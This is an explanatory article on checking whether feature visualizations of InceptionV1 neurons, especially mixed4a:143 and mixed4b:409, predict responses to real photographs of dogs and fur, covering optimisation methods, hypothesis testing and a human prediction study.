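# Testing a neuron's feature visualization against real photographs of dogs and fur

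## What is being tested, and on which network

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "Siberian husky" or "wine bottle". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the behaviour of these neurons, and nobody decides in advance what each one should detect. To find out what a particular neuron detects, researchers can compute an image that makes it respond strongly and then examine that image. If it looks like dog fur, they can test whether the neuron also responds to photographs of fur.

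A neuron whose feature visualization looks like a dog might not respond to photographs of dogs, or it might respond to them for some other reason. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a neuron whose visualization suggested the top of a dog's head but which responded mostly to fur texture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes another whose visualization suggested a dog's head, and photographs supported that interpretation. Both neurons are in the same network, InceptionV1, and a useful test has to distinguish a neuron that responds to dog heads from one that responds mostly to fur.

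### What a neuron computes

A photograph enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional neuron has a small block of weights that covers, say, 3 × 3 neighbouring positions of the layer below. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers lying under them, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

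$$a(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c}\; h_{x+i,\,y+j,\,c}\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the output of the layer below (the pixels themselves, for the first layer), $c$ runs over that layer's channels, $w$ are the weights and $b$ is the constant. $a(x,y)$ is the neuron's activation at position $(x,y)$. The weights are the same at every position, so a neuron that responds to a patch of fur in the top left corner responds to the same patch in the bottom right, apart from effects at the image's border.

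Here, a neuron is one whole channel of a layer. (Some papers, including *Feature Visualization*, also use the word for one channel at one position.) Each neuron is named by its layer and number, so mixed4a:143 is channel 143 of the layer mixed4a. A neuron's outputs at all positions form a grid called the activation map. In mixed4a the grid is 14 × 14, so each neuron produces 196 numbers for each photograph.

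To compare photographs, we have to reduce each one's 196 activations to a single number, such as the maximum or the mean. These two measures can rank the same photographs in opposite orders. Suppose a photograph of a small terrier on a lawn produces an activation of 50 at ten positions and 0 elsewhere, while one of a shaggy rug that fills the frame produces 5 everywhere. The terrier has the higher maximum (50 versus 5), but the rug has the higher mean (5 versus about 2.6).

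Real activation maps look more like the terrier's. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that most image positions, such as those on backgrounds, produce small activations. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found that one neuron for curved lines had an activation above zero in only 11% of cases. The mean therefore depends heavily on how much of the frame the dog fills, while the maximum can depend on a single unusual position. InceptionV1 uses both operations, taking local maxima between groups of layers and averaging over all positions just before the final classification.

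### InceptionV1 and its dogs

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, built InceptionV1 for a 2014 image recognition contest and entered it as GoogLeNet. Its main building block, the Inception module, splits a layer into parallel branches that process patches of different widths (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions, plus a branch that takes local maxima) and stacks their outputs together. Interpretability researchers call the network's nine modules mixed3a to mixed5b. Later classifiers are far more accurate, but InceptionV1 remains useful because so many people have studied its neurons one by one. *Feature Visualization* came with computed images for every channel, and researchers were still studying the network's internals in 2024.

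How much of the photograph can affect one activation? That region is the neuron's receptive field, and it grows from layer to layer, because each position summarises several positions of the layer below. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width in pixels:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the patch that layer $l$ covers and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Every layer with a stride of 2 doubles what each later layer adds. Applying the formula to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, and following the widest branch each time, gives the last column below.

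| Layer | Activation map | Neurons | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 587 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

From mixed4b onwards the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel image, but these sizes are upper limits. In mixed4a, a neuron in the 1 × 1 branch spans at most 107 pixels, and mixed4a:143 is one of these if the channel numbers follow the published order of the branches. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field in a bell curve, so the effective region is only a fraction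 of the theoretical one. Even so, 107 pixels is almost half the width of the image. A crop of that size from a photograph of a dog can easily include an eye, a collar or some grass along with the fur, and the activation is one number for the whole crop.

What the neurons detect also changes with depth. Google Research's (2017) blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* described a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Cammarata and colleagues place mixed4a at a transition from neurons that detect abstract shapes to neurons that detect things in the world, such as the rims of cups. One could expect to find either a fur detector or a crude dog detector in this layer, which is part of what makes the test difficult.

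The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection that had grown to 14,197,122 labelled images by August 2014. The contest used a subset with 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images in this subset and 50,000 validation images for checking a network on photographs it did not train on. To test fine distinctions, the organisers announced a new task on the 120 breeds in 2012 (ImageNet, 2012) and replaced 90 other categories in the main list with dog categories. Each category has 732 to 1,300 training images, so the network trained on between about 88,000 and 156,000 photographs of dogs. The validation set has another 6,000, at 50 per category.

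This largely explains why so many neurons in InceptionV1 concern dogs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce labelling errors, and the contest's scoring penalized naming the wrong breed as much as calling a dog a bus. The breeds are also hard to separate. Szegedy and colleagues give the example of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which most people would struggle to tell apart. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry in the dog task, points out that differences between breeds can be small while differences within a breed can be very large. Weights that pick up muzzle shape, ear shape or coat texture therefore reduce the error on 12% of the categories at once. Olah and colleagues find it unsurprising that the network developed many neurons for dog-related features. One could test this explanation directly by merging the 120 breeds into one category, retraining the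 network and counting the dog neurons.

### Synthetic images, photographs and two kinds of generalising

A feature visualization is a synthetic image made for one neuron. An optimisation procedure starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The procedure uses no photographs of dogs, so if fur appears, it is because fur-like pixels raised the activation. Olah and colleagues argue on this ground that a feature visualization establishes a causal link between what it shows and the neuron's response. The link holds for the synthetic image, which normally activates the neuron more strongly than any photograph would and is a different sort of input from an ordinary photograph of a spaniel.

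A dataset example is a real image from a dataset, chosen for the activation it causes in the neuron. Researchers usually run the whole dataset through the network and display the images with the highest activations, though they can also sample weaker ones to see where the response fades out. Dataset examples show how the neuron behaves on the inputs it actually gets, and they can reveal a kind of image that the visualization missed. Their weakness is that a photograph contains many features at once. If the top twenty images all show terriers, they also all show fur, dark eyes and wet noses, and researchers can't tell from the ranking which of these caused the activations. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the reason for optimising images, which separates the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them.

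A feature visualization can be said to "generalise" if it predicts the neuron's response to photographs at all. There is decent evidence that visualizations do this on average. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that synthetic images helped people predict a neuron's responses with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, although natural example images helped more. Because this figure is an average over many neurons, the visualization of any particular neuron may be less predictive.

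They can also mean that a result on one dataset's photographs holds for photographs from elsewhere. ImageNet's validation set cannot show whether it does. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers gathered the extra contest images by the same strategy as the training images and split them at random into validation and test sets. The validation photographs are new to the network, but they come from the same search engines and Flickr, were found with the same kind of query, and were vetted by paid workers in the same way.

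Other collections differ in ways that could easily affect how a neuron responds to fur. In PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, a dog fills 37.0% of the image on average, compared with 28.9% in the set for the ImageNet contest's object detection task, which has its own selection of images. A dog that fills more of the frame has coarser fur, measured in pixels, and a neuron with a fixed receptive field may respond to one coarseness and not to another. *Feature Visualization* warns that methods based on a dataset may be less helpful for understanding how the model will behave on different data. A neuron could therefore respond to fur throughout ImageNet but fail to respond to it in phone close-ups.

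### Three claims that a match might support

If photographs of fur activate the neuron strongly and photographs without fur mostly do not, one could take this to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the neuron responds to fur, that it responds only to fur, or that the network uses it as a fur detector.

To say that the neuron responds to fur is to say that fur itself raises its activation, rather than something that tends to appear with fur. Cammarata and colleagues call this causality in their study of curve neurons. They distinguish it from generality, which means that a neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Fur needs the same distinction, since a neuron might respond to long golden coats but not to short black ones. Olah and colleagues remark that people often lack clear language for the difference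 between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. Their example is a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which detect importantly different things but could have highly correlated activations. Both would pass a test that used only ordinary dog photographs.

Showing that the neuron responds *only* to fur requires photographs of everything else, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata and colleagues call the absence of a second function purity, and claim only that any secondary function of their curve neurons would have to be rare. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence about the same neurons, but they also do not fully exclude a rare second kind of stimulus. In practice, then, "only fur" describes how often and how strongly the neuron responds to other things.

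Photographs can show what activates the neuron, but whether the network uses it as a fur detector depends on the weights that connect it to later layers. For curve neurons, Olah and colleagues checked that the later neurons relying on them detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals. The equivalent for fur would be to find strong connections to neurons for dog heads or furry bodies. A neuron could track fur perfectly and have almost no influence on the classification. Olah and colleagues also found a signal for cars spread across neurons that mainly detect dogs, and they argue that later layers can recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. By the same reasoning, a neuron that also responds to car bodies could still serve the network as a fur detector.

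## Making the synthetic images and reading a hypothesis from them

A convolutional network is differentiable with respect to its input, so researchers can compute how much a neuron's activation would rise or fall if any given pixel of an image became slightly brighter. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights. To make a feature visualization, researchers keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels.

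### From random noise to a first image

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert begin with an image of random noise and change it in many small steps. In its simplest form, each step is

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \eta\,\nabla_I L(I_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the quantity to maximise and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla_I L$ has one entry for each number in the image (150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels). Each entry is the rate at which $L$ rises as the corresponding number increases, so each step changes the whole image in the direction that raises $L$ fastest.

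What should $L$ be? One option is the activation at a single position, which the article calls the neuron objective, using "neuron" in its narrower sense. The other is the channel objective, which covers all positions:

$$L_{\text{neuron}} = a(x_0, y_0) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{channel}} = \sum_{x,y} a(x,y)$$

The neuron objective produces the pattern once, inside the receptive field of the chosen position, while the channel objective can produce it all over the image because every position counts toward the objective. Most images in the article come from the channel objective. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b. It describes the mixed3a images as tilings of a small pattern and suggests that the neuron objective often helps in mixed4c, where the patterns are more complex.

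The choice between the channel and neuron objectives matters when one is looking for fur, because the channel objective repeats whatever the neuron detects across the whole image. It would fill the image with eyes if the neuron detected eyes. The repetition in an image covered with hair therefore isn't evidence that the neuron detects a texture. To find out, one has to look at what repeats or make a second image with the neuron objective.

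The tutorials for Lucid, the code library that accompanies the article, maximise the neuron's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. If the starting noise gave an output of zero at every position after that step, the gradient would also be zero and would provide no direction for changing the image.

### Why the first result is noise, and how to suppress it

On its own, this procedure produces fine speckle and checkerboards instead of fur. The image looks like nothing recognisable, yet activates the neuron strongly. These patterns are high-frequency, meaning that their brightness changes from one pixel to the next, whereas the brightness of a clear sky changes slowly across the frame. *Feature Visualization* connects them to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The paper reports that a long optimisation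 also brings out some of what the neuron genuinely detects, but that the speckle dominates.

They don't claim to fully understand why the speckle forms, but layers that move their filters by more than one position at a time seem to be an important part of the cause. The first layer of InceptionV1 has filters 7 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at each step, so pixels along one axis alternate between lying under four placements of the filter and lying under three. In two dimensions, some pixels receive contributions to their gradient from 16 placements and their diagonal neighbours from only 9, so the filter spacing alone produces a checkerboard pattern. Layers that take local maxima make this worse because they pass the gradient back only to the position that held the maximum.

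The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies, either by subtracting a multiple of the image's total variation (the summed differences between neighbouring pixels) from the objective or by blurring the image a little at every step. A Lucid notebook that reproduces the article's comparison for mixed4b:452 does both, with a weight of 0.25 on total variation. But real edges are high-frequency too, so the penalty discourages them along with the noise. This is a particular problem for fur, which consists of thin, adjacent light and dark lines. A strong enough penalty could turn a fur detector's visualization into a smooth brown blob, and a viewer would then form a hypothesis about colour.

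Random transformations are a more selective remedy. Before each step, the researchers shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly, so that the optimisation looks for an image that activates the neuron on average over these changes:

$$\max_I \;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L(\tau(I))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over all of them. A pattern that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's filters stops working after a shift of one pixel. A drawing of hair survives the shift, so it keeps accumulating from step to step.

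The introductory Lucid tutorial gives a rough idea of how much activation comes from the speckle. After 512 steps, the objective for mixed4a:476 was 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with random shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with larger shifts, scaling and rotation. These are single runs for one neuron, but they suggest that about half of the response to the unconstrained image depended on details that don't survive small changes of position, size and angle. The image that a person can read therefore activates the neuron less than the one that looks like noise.

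The third technique changes how the computer represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of those waves. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimisation adjusts the wave coefficients instead of the pixels:

$$I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the coefficients that the optimisation adjusts, $w$ is a fixed scale for each frequency, $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result into pixels. In photographs, broad waves carry far more energy than fine ones, so $w$ is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. A step of a given size in $z$ therefore changes coarse structure much more than fine detail. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured that correlation in the training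 set and removed it as well. They call the result a decorrelated parameterisation.

Adjusting decorrelated waves instead of pixels changes the path the optimisation takes but, unlike a penalty, doesn't change which images score highest. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently favours it, as it should for a neuron that responds to hair. In the same Lucid tutorial, the objective for mixed4a:2 reached 809 after 512 steps when the program adjusted pixels directly, and 1,191 when it adjusted decorrelated waves. The three researchers leave open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. The results kept improving as they added steps, so the search had not finished, which fits the idea that the technique only speeds it up. But the technique still seemed to reduce the speckle when every other safeguard was switched off.

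A learned model of photographs can restrict the search further, to realistic images, but then one doesn't know whether a detail comes from that model or from the network. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum from weakly to strongly constrained images. An image made with few constraints avoids misleading correlations but may have little to do with real use. Adding constraints makes it look more realistic but may bring the correlations back. Showing dataset examples is the most constrained end of the spectrum. The 2017 recipe is towards the weakly constrained end, so its images can count as evidence separate from the photographs.

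### The settings of 2017

Unless the article notes otherwise, its images come from 2,560 steps in the decorrelated Fourier representation. The optimiser was Adam, which adapts the size of the step separately for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program transformed the image in this order:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
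3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

These ranges are wide enough to break up a checkerboard but narrow enough to leave a dog's face intact. They also limit what we can infer from the image. If it shows hairs about three pixels thick, the neuron responds to hairs within about 5% of that thickness. The procedure didn't test hairs twice as thick, as the same dog's would be in a photograph taken from half the distance.

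### Tools and methods in 2025 and 2026

The original software, Lucid, is more dated than the method. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists its repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Lucent, an adaptation of Lucid for PyTorch by independent developers, includes InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, from 2024, used Lucent but modified its copy of the network to make sure it was identical to the one in the earlier studies. Anyone testing mixed4a:143 should do the same, because the number 143 refers to a channel in one particular set of trained weights, and a new training run would probably put something else in that channel.

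The recipe often fails on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the Fourier method to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, and found that the images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, even after they added transformations. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, which dates from the same year as InceptionV1, so their finding is no reason to distrust the 2017 images.

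Their replacement, MACO, splits each wave into its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests lie). It fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

$$I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \text{average magnitude over photographs}$$

MACO optimises only an image's phase and keeps its magnitude spectrum fixed, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. It uses only two transformations, random crops and added noise. The fixed spectrum may be a drawback for fur. Every image gets the same overall amount of fine detail, so a neuron's preference for unusually dense hair cannot appear in the image's overall spectrum. Horama's developers, whose library implements MACO, recommend Lucent for reproducing the 2017 work.

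Both approaches remained in use in 2025. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) optimises in the Fourier domain with random transformations, and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same technique to design images for a model that predicts brain responses. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and uses padding, shifts, scaling, rotation and a penalty on total variation. It applies this method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extended optimisation to the insides of image generators.

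Other recent methods move away from maximising an activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those caused by real reference images. For a neuron inside the network, the reference images are the patches of training photographs that activate it most. The results are much easier to recognise. When the researchers visualised whole categories for the network ResNet50, it assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended category, compared with 21.3% of the Fourier method's.

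VITAL has a drawback for testing a neuron against photographs, because it copies statistics from the patches that activate the neuron most strongly. If those patches all show terriers, the resulting image will resemble terriers partly for that reason. To limit this, the method weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron, so grass behind an animal counts for little. But eyes that occur with fur may still pass this filter if they contribute even slightly. A hypothesis read from a VITAL image needs to be tested on photographs that weren't used to make the image, because a match with the top training examples would be close to circular.

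Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a whole distribution:

$$q(I) \propto p(I)\,e^{\beta s(I)}$$

where $p(I)$ is the probability of image $I$ among natural images, $s(I)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. With $\beta = 0$ the result is ordinary images, and raising $\beta$ shifts the samples towards images that activate the feature. They draw the samples with a diffusion model, a generator trained on photographs, and test the approach on features of the vision model DINOv3. It is appealing that this gives a range of images with no special effort, but the generator is a learned model of photographs, with the ambiguity that brings. For a neuron in InceptionV1 the older recipe is still a sensible first choice, because it borrows so little from photographs.

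### Making several images that differ

The 2017 recipe usually gives one extreme image, and a neuron may respond to several different appearances, or facets. To bring these out, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise several images at once and reward them for differing. In *Feature Visualization*, they measure the difference with a tool from style transfer, the technique of repainting a photograph in the style of a painting. For each image they compute a Gram matrix $G$:

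$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_{x,y,i}\; h_{x,y,j}$$

Here $h_{x,y,i}$ is the output of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$ of the chosen layer. The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are both strongly active at the same positions. The matrix has one row and one column for each channel of the layer. The diversity term then compares every pair of images:

$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} \cos\theta_{ab}, \qquad \cos\theta_{ab} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{|g_a|\,|g_b|}$$

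Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the Gram matrices of images $a$ and $b$, each written as one long list of numbers. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bars give a list's length as a vector, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{ab}$ between the two lists. The cosine equals 1 when the lists are proportional. Because of the minus sign, the term increases as the lists become less similar, and the optimisation maximises it together with the activation. The Lucid notebook for mixed5a:9, a neuron that responds to balls, optimises four images at once and subtracts 100 times the similarity measure from the channel objective.

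An example shows what the term rewards. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for hair and one for eyes, and only two positions. Image $a$ has hair on the left and an eye on the right, each with an activation of 3, so its Gram matrix has 9 and 9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Image $b$ has hair at both positions, which gives 18 and 0 on the diagonal. The cosine between the two matrices is about 0.71, so replacing the eye with hair counts as a difference. Swapping the hair and the eye in image $a$ leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, because the matrix sums over all positions without recording where each feature is, so the cosine between the original and the swapped version is 1.

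The term therefore mostly rewards changes in which features appear in the image. It rewards changes in how they are arranged only when those changes are small enough for a single channel to detect. This makes it useful for testing whether a neuron needs eyes, but poorly suited to testing whether the eyes have to be above the nose.

The three researchers acknowledge two faults in the term that pushes the images to differ. It can make unrelated details, such as eyes, appear in the images. It can also split a neuron's facets unnaturally. For the ball neuron, one might have liked one image of soccer balls and another of golf balls, but nothing in the term favors that split. An older method by Wei and colleagues sorts the activations from training images into clusters and makes one image per cluster. This separates facets more naturally but depends on the dataset.

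An eye in one of the diverse images is weak evidence that the neuron responds to eyes, because the optimisation may have added it only to make that image unlike the others. An image without eyes is more informative. If it still activates the neuron strongly, the neuron does not need eyes. This conclusion requires checking each image's activation, since the optimisation can give up some activation to make the images differ more.

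### mixed4a:143, from dog heads to fur

The simple visualization of mixed4a:143 shows two eyes and curved edges that all bend downwards. *Feature Visualization* points out that someone who saw only this image might infer that the neuron detects the top of a dog's head.

The images made with the diversity term contradict that reading. Some contain no eyes, and one includes edges that curve upwards. A detector for the top of a head should need eyes, or at least the downward curve of the skull, but the neuron responded without them. The images all show fur. The three researchers therefore broadened their hypothesis to say that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. They then looked at dataset examples and found that these broadly agreed with it. One example was a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

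The photograph of the spoon is probably the most useful in the set. A furry dog's head fits both hypotheses, so more photographs of dogs' heads would not have helped to choose between them. The spoon photograph contains no dog, eyes or skull, so the neuron must be responding to the spoon's surface. This also shows that the neuron responds to things that look like fur as well as to fur itself, which photographs of dogs could not have shown.

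The evidence is still thin in places. The article gives no count of how many dataset examples contained fur, and "broadly" could allow for quite a few exceptions. The spoon resembled fur in both colour and texture, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. The eyes in the first image most likely appeared because eyes raise this neuron's activation somewhat, even though it can respond strongly without them. The diversity term can't explain them, because that image was made without it. "Mostly fur texture" allows for some response to eyes, and photographs could show how large that response is.

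A fur neuron in this layer is also plausible because earlier layers already detect fur. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in mixed3b that detect fur parting in a particular direction, like the hair on a person's head. The network builds them from simpler fur detectors in mixed3a. Neurons in mixed4a could combine these hair detectors to detect either a broader texture or part of a head.

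### mixed4b:409 and its three readings

The same problem arises one layer later, this time starting from photographs. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah shows photographs that activate mixed4b:409 and asks whether the neuron is a dog head detector. He points out that the photographs would also fit a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a special kind of fur that occurs only on heads.

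Both alternatives are plausible. A mixed4b neuron's receptive field is wide enough to take in the whole head even if only the snout has an effect. The neuron could also be responding to head fur, because the hair on a dog's face is often shorter than on its body and runs outwards from the nose. Ordinary portraits show all of these parts together, so we can't use them to tell the three readings apart.

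The synthetic image can separate these possibilities because the optimisation started from noise and added only what raised the activation. A pure snout detector should have produced snouts without eyes, and a detector of head fur should have produced hair without a nose. The image of mixed4b:409 instead contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged in an overall structure, and Olah concludes that the neuron responds to something more like a dog head.

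He calls this a confirmation on his slide, which is somewhat too strong. The optimisation adds whatever raises the activation, even slightly, so the image shows that eyes, snout and fur all contribute, but not how much each does. A neuron that depended 90% on the snout might still produce an image with eyes. The first image of mixed4a:143 had eyes too, and that neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur. The case for mixed4b:409 is better because its image shows more of the head, with the parts in a recognisable arrangement, but the inference is of the same kind and deserves the same check with diverse images and photographs.

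A fourth reading comes from Olah and colleagues' discussion of how InceptionV1 detects dog heads in general. The network could respond to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of where each part is. For the dog-head neurons whose connections they traced, they found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. One neuron for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side. They were surprised that training had produced something so elaborate when a jumble would have been easier. These findings make the jumble reading less likely for mixed4b:409 but don't exclude it.

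### Writing a hypothesis that photographs can refute

"This neuron detects fur" is hard to refute because almost any result can be made to fit it. If a smooth-haired dog activates the neuron, we can say that the dog has some fur. If a sheepdog doesn't, we can say that the photograph may have been blurred. A loose label can also fit the photographs well enough to hide a better description of the neuron. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* interprets one neuron, mixed3b:372, as a detector of whiskers pointing left, although its activations correlated best with cats.

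A workable rule is to write down four things before looking at any activations on the test photographs:

- a visible property that is supposed to cause the response;
- the closest rival property that would explain the same synthetic image;
- a kind of photograph for which the two predict different activations;
- the result that would count against the hypothesis.

A person must be able to judge the property from the photograph alone. *Curve Detectors* is a good model. To count as a curve, an image had to contain one that crossed most of its width in roughly the orientation of the feature visualization, and a curve more than 45 degrees off went into a separate category. For fur, one could require separate hairs to be visible over at least half of the photograph. "Strongly" also needs a numerical threshold, such as an activation that only 1% of randomly chosen photographs exceed.

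For mixed4a:143, the hypothesis would be that visible hair activates the neuron strongly whether or not the photograph contains eyes or a head. The rival hypothesis is that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head. Photographs of a sheepdog's flank, with the head out of frame, can be compared with photographs of the face of a Weimaraner, a breed whose coat is so short and sleek that hardly any hair is visible. If the Weimaraner faces typically produce activations at least as high as the sheepdog flanks, the fur hypothesis is wrong. If the flanks produce higher activations than the Weimaraner faces, but faces of shaggy dogs produce higher ones still, the eyes in the first visualization probably reflected a real but smaller contribution. Because the spoon matched fur in colour as well as texture, the set should include black and white coats and some smooth brown objects. If the neuron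 responded to polished wood but not to black poodles, it would be responding to colour.

For mixed4b:409, the hypothesis is that the neuron needs the snout and eyes together, in their usual places, and each rival predicts a different pattern:

| Photograph | Whole head | Snout | Fur found only on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face from the front | strong | strong | strong |
| Close-up of the snout, eyes out of frame | weak | strong | weak, if little fur shows |
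| Back of the head, no eyes or snout | weak | weak | strong |
| Face with the snout hidden behind a ball | weaker than the full face | weak | strong |
| Furry flank, no head | weak | weak | weak |

Most collections of dataset examples are filled with photographs like the one in the first row, which don't help choose between the columns. The last row only rules out a general fur detector like mixed4a:143. The middle three rows are the most useful for choosing between the columns. For example, the head hypothesis fails if close-ups of snouts activate the neuron about as strongly as full faces do.

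The jumble of parts has no column because unedited photographs can't test it, since every real dog has its eyes above its snout. Testing it would require cutting up photographs and rearranging the pieces, or rendering dog heads from a 3D model, which Olah and colleagues suggest for producing heads at chosen angles.

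## How well people predict responses to photographs from synthetic images

A synthetic image is a good source of hypotheses only if it helps people predict how the neuron responds to photographs. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues measured how much it helps, using the trained copy of InceptionV1 that comes with Lucid. The 82% accuracy mentioned earlier is one of their results.

### The forced-choice task

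In each trial, a participant sees two photographs, the queries, in the middle of the screen. One activates a particular neuron strongly and the other activates it very weakly. Nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly appear on one side of the queries, and nine that activate it as little as possible appear on the other. The participant picks the query they think activates the neuron strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right half the time. The screen then shows the correct answer, so participants can improve with practice.

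The researchers varied the references. Some blocks of trials used photographs, others used synthetic images, and a control condition had no references. They made the synthetic images with the 2017 settings, the channel objective and the diversity term. For the weakly activating side, they reversed the optimisation to lower the activation.

All the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set. For each neuron, the researchers ranked the 50,000 photographs by the neuron's output, averaged over all positions. They took the strong query from ranks 91 to 110, the weak query from the bottom 20, and the strongly activating reference photographs also from the top 110. For a fur neuron, someone might therefore have to choose between a photograph of a sheepdog and one of a fire engine. The researchers made the task this easy because they wanted an upper bound on how helpful the images can be.

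Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 neurons. The researchers drew 36 at random, one from each of the four branches of each Inception module, and picked the other nine by hand because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 neurons. It also varied whether participants saw one reference image or nine, and whether they saw weakly activating ones. The main trials included neither mixed4a:143 nor mixed4b:409, so the results show what to expect from a typical neuron in the network, not how these two behave.

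### Photographs were the better references

| Experiment and references | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| I: nine strong, nine weak | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| II: nine strong, nine weak | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| II: one strong | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The ± values are two standard errors. Without references, participants in Experiment I scored close to 50%, so the synthetic images clearly helped. But the photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, helped more. People who saw the photographs were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

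The score for synthetic images fell from 82% in Experiment I to 72% in Experiment II, although the format was the same, while the score for photographs barely changed. Sixty of the 80 neurons in Experiment II were new, and each participant had fewer trials per format in which to learn from the feedback, and either change could have contributed to the drop. Reports that quote the 82% should probably include the 72% as well.

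The last row of the table is closest to how readers usually see a feature visualization, as one striking picture in an article. People shown one synthetic image were right 64% of the time. Someone who had seen only the first image of mixed4a:143 would also have had just one synthetic image to judge from.

Expertise made no significant difference in Experiment II (p = 0.44). Neurons that the researchers had picked by hand had no significant advantage over the others with synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59), though pooling the two showed a small advantage (p = 0.035). With only nine hand-picked neurons, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is some reassurance that published visualizations aren't wildly unrepresentative.

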